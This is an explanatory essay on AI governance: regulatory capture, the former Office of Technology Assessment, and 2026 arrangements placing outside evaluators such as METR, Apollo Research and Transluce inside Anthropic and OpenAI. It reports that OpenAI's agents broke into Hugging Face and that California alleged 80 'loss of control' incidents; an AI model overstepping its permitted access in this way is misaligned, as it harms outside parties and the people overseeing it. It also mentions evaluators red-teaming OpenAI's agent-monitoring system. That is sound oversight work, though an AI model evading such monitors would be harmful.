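When companies write a standard so that one maker's charger fits another's phone, they usually want the same thing as the public. But an AI safety standard can determine how much testing a company has to pay for, so the company's interests may differ from the public's. Reuel and colleagues warn that this makes standards bodies vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

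In January 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that just over half the members of JTC 21, the committee that missed the deadline for the EU's AI standards, came from companies or consultancies. This doesn't prove the standards are biased. National bodies also vote on the drafts, and company engineers know things about their systems that nobody else does. But a large company can pay an employee to attend meetings for years, while a charity or a university department usually can't. Governments could pay for independent members' time, which would be cheap compared with most research programmes.

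Regulatory capture can happen without corruption. If officials hear about a proposed test mainly from the people who would pay for it, they may sincerely come to believe that it is impractical. Outsiders can correct this if they know enough, much as Honda's engine undermined American carmakers' claims in the 1970s that exhaust limits were impractical.

Capture can also lead to strict rules. Reuel and colleagues note that badly designed registration, disclosure or approval requirements can favour large, established companies by making it harder for others to enter the market. A large developer might therefore support an expensive safety test that it can afford and a start-up can't. A regulator needs some technical knowledge to tell whether such a test protects the public or only the company proposing it.

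### Technical answers to political questions

Critics also accuse technical researchers of "techno-solutionism", or offering technical fixes for problems of values and power. Engineers can, for example, narrow the gaps in error rates that Gender Shades found in face recognition. But a system that recognises everyone equally well may make it easier for the police to follow people through a city, and whether they should do so is a political question. A government that asks only engineers for advice may get a more accurate system without debating whether to use it.

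Researchers in technical AI governance largely accept this criticism. Reuel and colleagues write that solving every open problem in their survey "will not have solved AI governance". They think some matters depend mainly on other kinds of work, such as giving the countries that AI affects a proper part in international decisions. They also take no position on whether the policies their tools would support are desirable.

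They warn that governments could misuse some of the tools. A system that reports what AI chips are doing could reveal a secret training run, but it could also let a government spy unreasonably on people who use the chips for legitimate purposes. Some aims also conflict. For instance, giving outsiders broad access to a model can make the model harder to protect from theft.

This reply addresses the charge that the researchers are naive, but not the worry about how their work will be used. A tool makes some policies easier to carry out than others, and a government that buys a monitoring system may use it for purposes its inventors opposed. Design can reduce this danger a little. For example, a chip that reports only very large computing jobs reveals less than one that reports everything. Legislators would still have to decide who may see the reports and what happens to an official who abuses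 them.

The criticism can also go too far, because political decisions often depend on facts that only technical work can establish, such as whether a watermark survives editing. If officials don't have a trustworthy source for these facts, companies' lobbyists will offer their own version.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress once had an office to study technical questions for its members, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the two parties, oversaw it. Its staff consulted industry, universities and other groups, then set out the policy options and usually left the choice to Congress. They produced about 750 studies, including one in 1988 on using seismology to verify limits on nuclear tests.

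OTA sometimes reached conclusions that the government disliked. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, which concluded that a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles was too remote a prospect to guide policy. President Reagan had proposed such a defence the year before. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused.

Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, when its new Republican majority was cutting spending. OTA cost only about $20 million a year. Some members thought it was biased towards Democrats, and others complained that its reports, which often took more than a year, arrived too late to be useful. The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could bring the office back just by funding it. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a larger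 science and technology team that does some of the same work.

A revived OTA could help legislators set priorities and write better AI laws, but it would not enforce them. It would also have to work much faster, since several generations of models might appear while it prepared one report. It would not depend on companies, but it would still depend on politicians for funding, so they could abolish it as easily as before.

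### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do damage while its developer is using it only in-house, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which testing the model alone can't reveal. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

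On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let evaluators do this. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same, including "employee-like access". Both companies then negotiated the terms with the evaluators. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors on 22 September. Under one of them, the company gets time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such delays are common practice for security flaws, which criminals could otherwise exploit, but they also let the company influence when the public finds out.

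Anthropic announced its first arrangement of this kind with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed.

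The right to publish is an improvement. Five days later METR released an older work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied entirely on the company's own internal report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

A company's veto over publication makes published reviews harder to trust, even if the veto is never used. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, four of them critical, and companies block three of the critical ones. The public then sees seven reviews, of which only one (14% instead of 40%) is critical, and gets the wrong overall impression even if every published review is honest.

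OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with most of what the company's own risk assessors can see | No veto, but Anthropic can make narrow redactions |
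| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and records and pre-approved employees | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests and records | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only in-house |

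Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. METR's work at OpenAI will at first cover a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR proposed. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but notes that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That may be the most useful thing an outsider could check, since those commitments are voluntary.

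Assessors will also find it hard to learn things informally. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale says that none of them can read employees' Slack messages to each other. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo Research, its staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

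In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He and Mikita Balesni said they believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor anything that isn't clearly permitted.

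The evaluators did get several concessions. Transluce will report what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research can explain publicly how the restrictions affected its conclusions. Readers will know roughly where the gaps are, which is more than a company's own safety report usually reveals.

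### Money, time and staff

Evaluators differ in how much they depend on the companies' money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI for its pilot. But several developers have given METR access to their models and free use of them, and an evaluator can lose access even if it takes no money. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has more at stake financially, because Anthropic pays for its work and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

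Access is of limited use without enough people to review the material. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI gave them a total of six days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The agents involved had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them all at one minute each would take three people about 49 eight-hour days. The researchers used AI agents for much of the analysis, and described them as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More staff would have helped, as would research on making such agents more reliable.

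Small teams can still find important problems when the task is narrow. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses, which METR published in October. OpenAI cooperated with the test, so an evaluator that depends on a company's permission can evidently publish unwelcome results. It is much less clear what happens when a company doesn't want to be tested.

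Technical research could reduce some of this dependence. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers describe a test in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This would let a government reuse the same secret test. But the method would not show whether the company had handed over the right model, or whether its managers had ignored a warning.

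### Access by right

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the officials whom financial regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is legal power. A bank can't choose its examiners, set the scope of their work or dismiss them, but an AI company can. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs adds that large banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established practice, while six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

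In the United States, banks also help pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees to a federal regulator. An AI law could similarly require developers to pay a levy, with a public body choosing the evaluators and deciding what they may see. The law would have to be specific about access. The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

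Legal power would not remove the risk of capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks. Moving examiners between companies every few years might help, but it would waste some of what they had learned about each company's systems, and governments would need many more qualified people than they have now.

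A lawsuit can sometimes uncover more than an embedded evaluator can. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case proceeds, the state can ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages, and can question employees under oath without being limited to a list the company approved. The state would get this evidence only after the alleged harm, and would need its own experts to understand it.
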